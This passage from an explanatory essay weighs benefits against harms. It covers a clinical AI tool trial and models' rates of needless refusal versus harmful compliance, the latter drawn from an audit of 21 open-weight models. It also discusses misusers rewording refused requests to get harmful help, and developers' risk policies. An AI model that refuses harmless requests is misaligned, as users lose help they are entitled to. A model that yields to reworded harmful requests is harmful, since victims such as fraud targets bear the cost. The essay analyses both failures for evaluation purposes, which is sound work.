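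That is 28 times the NNT for treatment errors. The true figure would be higher if some failures have other causes, such as a disease that no treatment would have cured in time. It would be lower if the tool mainly catches the most dangerous errors. It may do so, since Korom and colleagues found a larger reduction in treatment errors, 18%, in visits where the tool had raised a red alert about treatment.

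In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, similarly explains that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves, so even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change few outcomes. For example, a patient with a cold who receives an unnecessary antibiotic will usually recover anyway.

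Intermediate outcomes are still useful because they respond directly to what the tool does, and a study can measure them with far fewer patients. They may also pick up benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear, such as those of diagnosing high blood pressure early. However, the trial found no significant difference in how often clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. Avoiding unnecessary medicines may be worthwhile even if no patient recovers faster. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient to run, not counting development and staff time.

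### What the trial was too small to detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which would be an NNT of 100. Nothing in the first study suggested so large an effect on patients. Detecting the 12.7% reduction forecast above would take roughly 130,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospital admission or death could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

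They list other reasons the trial might have missed a benefit. Clinicians with the tool worked in the same buildings as those without it and could pass on what they had learned, and Penda's standard of care was already high. Models newer than GPT-4o may also give better advice.

The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. If they were right, the rule of three puts the upper limit on serious harm caused by AI Consult at 3 ÷ 4,693, or about one patient in 1,560. Across the 400,000 visits that Penda handles each year, that limit would still allow about 250 cases. Attribution is also difficult, because a patient hospitalized after bad advice may look much like one who would have been hospitalized anyway. Harm from bad advice is plausible,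 since experts who reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

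## Could helpfulness and harm in AI systems share one weighted scale

A chatbot can fail in two opposite ways. Needless refusal means turning down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, while harmful compliance means giving help that the system should have withheld, such as a convincing script for a fraud. A developer who makes a model more cautious may accept more needless refusals in order to prevent some frauds, much as a patient may accept nausea to avoid a stroke. Developers and researchers already weigh the two failures against each other, although they often leave the weights unstated.

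### Weights in scores and training

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, tested a way of making a model refuse harmful requests by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. Their main measure is a subtraction:

Score = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

A perfect model would score 100 points, and a model that refused everything would score 0. The formula implicitly gives both rates a weight of 1, so refusing one more percentage point of harmful requests offsets refusing one more percentage point of harmless ones.

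If a formula gives equal weight to the rates of harmful compliance and needless refusal, the weight it gives a single event depends on how common harmful requests are. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, a percentage point is 10 requests on either side, so one harmful compliance counts as much as one needless refusal. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a percentage point covers 999 times as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so one harmful compliance counts as much as 999 needless refusals. This resembles the range error in multi-criteria decision analysis, where the same weight means something different when the range behind it changes.

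Yeon and colleagues also used equal weights to build their system. They chose adjustments to the model using three scores, one of which was the reduction in harmful compliance minus the rate of needless refusals. Someone who thought harmful compliance was ten times as bad as needless refusal might have chosen different adjustments.

Weights also enter through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, a developer rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would. A simple way to reward helpfulness and penalise harm together is:

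Reward = helpfulness score − λ × harm score

Here λ is the weight of harm relative to helpfulness. Suppose an answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while a refusal scores 0 for both. With λ = 2, the answer's total score is 5 − (2 × 2) = 1, so training favours answering. With λ = 3, the total is 5 − (3 × 2) = −1, so training favours refusal. A developer who raises λ from 2 to 3 therefore changes the model's behaviour on every request of this kind.

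In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods fix the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for all requests, and that models therefore refuse harmless questions and help with dangerous ones. Their method, for models that handle images as well as text, sets the weights for each request. GPT-4o rates sample answers from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and picks one of five preset pairs of weights. A request where helpfulness is the main concern can get weights of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness, and a neutral one gets 0.5 for each. An answer rated 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness would total 2 with the first pair and 0.5 with the second.

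Wen and colleagues report that their models beat the alternatives by 5% to 20% on most safety benchmarks for this type of model. Letting the balance depend on the request is sensible, but giving harmlessness a weight of zero is risky because it removes the penalty for a dangerous answer if GPT-4o has misjudged the request. It also gains little when the request is harmless, since good answers will score well for harmlessness anyway.

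The method also tends to shift weight towards whichever quality GPT-4o rates more consistently over five attempts. A quality can therefore gain weight because its ratings are more certain, even if it matters no more than the other. Experts make a similar mistake when they give less weight to poorly studied side effects. The weights come from another AI model, whereas drug researchers try to get them from the people a treatment will affect.

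### An audit of 21 models

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of failure in 21 models (their full results table lists 22). All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They included Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and several regional models, but not GPT, Claude or Gemini. Most were small, and the newest came out in early 2025, so the results may not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

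The table shows some of the rates on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless requests look dangerous at first sight:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

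Across the models, the correlation between the rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with more needless refusals always had less harmful compliance, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how often it will help with harmful requests.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The published rates for all 22 models give a correlation of −0.02, but leaving out Airavata, which did badly on both measures, changes it to about −0.38. Neither figure is statistically significant with so few models. The audit therefore rules out a very tight link between the two failures, but not a moderate one. It also does not show what happens when a developer makes a particular model more cautious.

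It does show that a choice between models may need no weights. Qwen-2.5-7B had lower rates of both failures than Llama-3-8B, so it is better on these two criteria whatever their weights. Qwen-2.5-32B did at least as well on both as every other model except Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which refused slightly fewer harmless requests but complied with 14% and 16% of the harmful ones. However, neither measure covers the quality of the answers, so a model that answered every harmless question wrongly would still have a needless refusal rate of zero.

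The harm figures are also less reliable than the refusal figures. Two of the audited models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, also served as judges of the answers. The correlation between their estimates was 0.99 for needless refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. On ToxiGen, a set of hateful and neutral statements about social groups, one judge estimated Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

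One of the two researchers then read 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed and agreed with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. These counts add up to more than 50, which is possible only if the check treated some of the differing labels as equivalent.

### From benchmark rates to real requests

Let model A be Llama-3-8B, with its 11.12% needless refusals and 0.30% harmful compliance, and let model B be an invented model with 2% and 5%. Neither dominates, so the choice needs a weight. Let w be the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one harmful compliance, and p the share of requests that are harmful. The average cost per request, measured in needless refusals, is:

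- Model A: (1 − p) × 0.1112 + p × 0.0030 × w
- Model B: (1 − p) × 0.02 + p × 0.05 × w

Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even weight, above which A is the better model:

Break-even weight = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × (0.1112 − 0.02) ÷ (0.05 − 0.0030) = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × 1.94

| Share of requests that are harmful | Extra needless refusals with A, per million requests | Harmful compliances avoided with A | Break-even weight |
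|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,600 | 23,500 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 82,080 | 4,700 | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 90,288 | 470 | about 190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91,109 | 47 | about 1,900 |

If half of all requests are harmful, model A is better as long as one harmful compliance is worse than about two needless refusals. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful compliance has to be worse than about 1,900 needless refusals for A to be better. Someone who thinks a harmful compliance is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer A when one request in 10 is harmful and model B when one in 100 is, even though each model behaves the same way in both cases.

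In the last row, choosing A over B avoids one harmful compliance for about every 21,000 requests (the NNT) and adds one needless refusal for every 11 (the NNH). On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the NNT would be 43 and the NNH would be 22.

The kind of harmless request matters as much as the number of harmful ones. OR-Bench's harmless requests resemble dangerous ones by design, and most people seldom ask such questions. Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of the prompts in BOLD, a mostly harmless set taken from Wikipedia. Suppose one in 100 real harmless requests is like those in OR-Bench, and neither model refuses any of the others. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, A then produces about 911 extra needless refusals per million requests instead of 91,109, and the break-even weight falls from about 1,900 to 19.

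By comparison, sampling error in A's rate of harmful compliance has little effect on the break-even weight. The published margin of error, 0.42 percentage points, implies that the benchmark had about 650 harmful requests, so A's 0.30% comes from about two answers. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 0.72%, but with equal numbers of both kinds of request, the break-even weight would range only from 1.8 to 2.1. If A's rate were ten times as high, matching the gap between the two judges on ToxiGen, the break-even weight would be 4.6.

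Choosing between A and B therefore requires knowing how often each kind of request occurs in real use, as well as the benchmark rates. A developer can estimate these frequencies by sampling conversations, but outsiders usually can't access the conversations.

### What a needless refusal costs

Even with good frequencies, counting each case as one unit is a problem because cases differ in severity. One needless refusal may delay a student by half a minute, while another leaves a carer without urgent information about a medicine. Harmful compliance varies even more, from a cruel joke to help with a weapon.

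People also disagree about what to count. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) points out that different groups care about different harms and benefits, and that no definition of unfairness is universally accepted. An average can hide effects that one group would consider decisive. For example, on ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6%.

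Medicine has the same difficulty, and careful analysts separate outcomes such as strokes by severity before weighting them. Researchers could do this for AI and run choice experiments in which people pick between, say, an assistant that refuses one harmless medical question in 20 and one that gives dangerous advice once in 2,000. They could also report results separately for groups that a model treats differently.

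A break-even weight makes the task easier because nobody needs an exact figure. If the break-even weight is 19 and the harmful requests are all for usable fraud scripts, most people would probably agree that one script is worse than 19 refusals, but they might not agree if the weight were 1,900. A scale for one use, such as medical advice or programming, is more realistic than one that covers everything people ask a chatbot.

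### Harm to people who never used the model

The invented tablet harms only people who choose to take it. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraud written with a chatbot's help bears a risk she didn't choose, while other people benefit from using the chatbot. Asking users how much harm they would accept would give the wrong weights, because they would be accepting it on someone else's behalf.

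Governments nevertheless make this kind of trade when they set speed limits, which balance drivers' time against pedestrians' lives. The usual remedy is to take the weights from the public, including people likely to be harmed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers and governments set limits on AI risk through deliberation among many groups. Deliberation does not mean that the people harmed have consented, but withholding a useful model also affects people who were not consulted, such as patients whose doctors could have made fewer errors with it.

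Consent is also an issue among users. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts in technology, ethics, policy and clinical care about tools such as ChatGPT that people use for emotional support. They left out patients and users because they wanted to know how designers should handle harms that nobody can yet fully observe.

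The experts agreed that a tool's risks should be commensurate with the benefits it guarantees, but they disagreed about what "commensurate" meant. One case was a hypothetical therapy chatbot that could cure a severe, otherwise untreatable mental illness but carried life-and-death risks for a small subset of users. Some experts considered it responsible to offer this tool, as regulators sometimes do with a breakthrough drug, while others had serious reservations. Their disagreement resembles the one over whether enough relief can ever make up for a death.

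The drug analogy works best when the people at risk are also the ones who stand to gain. Patients who take natalizumab accept a small risk of a brain infection for a large benefit to themselves. A chatbot that mildly cheers up a million healthy people but deepens the despair of a few suicidal ones harms different people from those it helps. Few people would think the suicidal users had been treated fairly, even if the total benefit outweighed the total harm.

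Safeguards may ease the conflict better than changing the weights would. Clinicians in the interviews called a proper assessment of suicide risk and a guaranteed referral to care "non-negotiable". The European drug regulator likewise singled out the people at greatest risk when it excluded patients with two copies of a risk gene from treatment with lecanemab.

### Misusers who try again

A fraudster whose request fails can raise the chance of success by trying again, whereas patients don't try to have a major bleed. Al Hasan and Biswas set each model to give its most likely answer, so repeating a request word for word would have gained nothing, but a determined person would reword it.

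If each new wording has an independent chance of success equal to the model's benchmark rate, a misuser who makes 100 attempts has a 26% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once against model A, and a more than 99% chance against model B. A's advantage shrinks from a factor of 17 on a single attempt to less than 4. Real misusers could do better, because they learn from each failure and share what works.

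Yeon and colleagues found that their method held up well against attackers who knew little or nothing about how it worked, but attackers with full access weakened it substantially. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its standard for preventing the misuse of its models to make known chemical and biological weapons. It does not guarantee this, because attackers continually adapt.

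Doctors face a similar problem with antibiotics, since an old cure rate may no longer hold once bacteria evolve resistance. They still use cure rates but keep measuring them. The equivalent for AI would be to give skilled testers a fixed number of hours to obtain harmful help, record how often they succeed, and repeat the test after release. Each result would apply only to those testers on that date, but it would still be more informative than a rate from a fixed list of questions.

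### Catastrophes nobody has measured

There is no rate to put in the table for a harm such as an engineered pandemic. By the rule of three, a million test conversations without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to three per million. At that rate, a model that handled a billion conversations could cause 3,000 catastrophes, so passing such a test provides almost no reassurance. Raman and colleagues observe that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range, while a regulator needs a clear line.

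A break-even calculation can show whether the range of risk estimates is narrow enough to be useful. Suppose that releasing a model would do as much good each year as saving 500 lives, and that the feared catastrophe would kill a million people. The release does net harm if it raises the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 2,000. If every credible estimate of the increase is below one in 10,000, the benefits are larger than the expected harm. If the estimates run from one in a million to one in 100, the calculation can't settle the question, and the developer should say so.

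The approach fails for the worst cases. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the break-even probability is one in 16 million a year, and no existing method can reliably distinguish that from one in a million. Raman and colleagues recommend adding safety margins and erring on the side of caution when data are scarce. In a weighted model, that could mean a fixed upper limit on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which a release would have to meet before anyone added up its benefits. Someone would still have to choose the limit and show that the AI system's risk was below it.

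### What people could do without the model

Some harmful information is available in any library. Suppose that 40 of model B's 50 harmful compliances per million requests give people nothing they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, so only 10 add to the harm. If the same is true of four fifths of model A's compliances, choosing A prevents 9.4 real harms per million requests instead of 47, and the break-even weight rises from about 1,900 to about 9,700. Needless refusals would also do less harm if refused users quickly found the answer somewhere else.

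This question concerns the comparator, and a controlled experiment can answer parts of it. Investigators can give one group access to the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that requires similar skills. Raman and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a model with a suitable base case to judge whether its added risk is minimal or substantial.

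Choosing the base case is harder. For help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's example of a base case is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which stays the same as technology improves. Elsewhere, its policy allows a "marginal risk analysis", which accounts for the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

Measuring a model's risk against rival models can hide a large risk. Suppose four companies release equally capable models, any one of which would double the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 2%. Each company can truthfully claim that its own release adds nothing because the other three models are already available, even though the four together have doubled the risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that several developers measure risk relative to competitors in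 this way, which could let standards fall across the industry.

Reporting absolute risk alongside marginal risk avoids part of this problem, and Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. Benefits and harms also need the same comparator. If a developer measures its model's benefits against a world without AI, but counts only the harm the model adds to what rivals already cause, it is mixing two scales, as happens when drug benefits and harms are reported in mismatched terms.

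### What developers and regulators do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must contain a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether, and if so why, the company believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified.

If the company considers industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis, the report must also compare the company's models with competitors' and discuss the benefits of continuing. If that analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report.

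The policy doesn't specify a unit of benefit, a set of weights or a maximum probability of catastrophe. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, but the policy requires only an assessment of the overall level of risk. This is similar in form to the FDA's approach of structured judgement explained in words, but the FDA judges a company's case for a drug, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge their own company's case. The policy requires outside review only in some circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

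According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy instead listed the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place. No amount of benefit could offset a failure to meet this minimum requirement.

Anthropic explains the change by arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong safety case, if it clearly leads its competitors. The argument for the change is reasonable if a pause would leave the least careful companies in front, but any company that wanted to continue could make it.

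In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the developer states its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. An example would be "no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people". Every developer scored below 25% on defining its tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could check.

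Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find it hard to examine. Similarly, a drug committee that publishes its verdict without its weights has still weighed benefit against risk, but outsiders can't easily examine how. The study's overall scores for company documents ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. These scores measure what the documents contain, not how the companies behave, and they may not reflect Anthropic's rewritten policy because the study first appeared in December 2025. None of the four areas the study covers concerns benefits, so even a perfect score would not show that a model was worth its risks.

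In Europe, scholars disagree about whether the law calls for weighing at all. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including violations of fundamental rights. Nobody can sensibly state how much convenience would make up for an unfair trial, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right.

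Gasiola and colleagues reply that the Act already involves balancing. For example, it bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical and safety purposes. The intrusion is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the purpose. This is good evidence that the legislators weighed benefits against harms when writing the rules, but weaker evidence that companies should put numbers on rights. Gasiola and colleagues favour a method that considers severity first.

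They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company that may choose how to calculate risk picks a method that puts its product in a less regulated class. Neither the impact assessment for the Act nor the European Commission's later guidelines provides a specific method. The FDA advises drug companies to specify their analysis in advance, which would help here too.

### An effects table for a release

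Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new general-purpose chatbot. The natural comparator is withholding it, which leaves people using the current model and whatever else is available. The table below lists the main effects and marks which cells anyone could fill in with measured data today.

| Effect | Measure | With the new model | Without it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help | Tasks done correctly per 1,000 requests, by type of task | Partly | Partly | Controlled trials cover only a few uses, such as advice to clinicians |
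| Needless refusal | Refusals per 1,000 real harmless requests | Partly | Yes, by the developer | Before release, only tests and small trials |
| Harmful advice to users | Users harmed per 100,000 a year | No | No | Studies measure errors more easily than injuries |
| Harmful compliance | Successes per 100 hours of skilled attempts | Partly | Partly | Attackers adapt, and judges disagree about what is harmful |
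| Crime made possible by the model | Victims per million users a year | No | No | Few cases come to light, and some would have happened anyway |
| Suicides and other crises | Cases per million users a year | No | No | Lawsuits allege individual cases but give no rate |
| Catastrophe | Yearly probability, with a range | Judgement only | Judgement only | No observed rate |

The cells a developer can fill mostly describe how the model responds to a request, while those about what then happens to people stay empty. The medical studies in Nairobi had the same gap. They clearly showed that AI Consult reduced clinicians' errors but did not prove that it affected patients' recovery.

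Leaving out the empty rows would give those harms a weight of zero. The belimumab table, which includes a row for unobserved tumours, is a better precedent. A developer could likewise include a row for catastrophe, listing the range of its experts' estimates beside the break-even probability.

The table has no column for weights, and nobody has collected weights for most of these effects. Some decisions could still be made without them. If a new model answered more questions correctly than the current one, refused fewer harmless requests and resisted skilled attackers for longer, the remaining argument would be about the last three rows and whether the new model's greater abilities made those harms more likely.

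Some of the missing information would be easy to provide. A developer could take a random sample of real conversations and publish how many requests were harmful and how many harmless ones looked dangerous. In the comparison of models A and B, the first figure changed the break-even weight by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 100.
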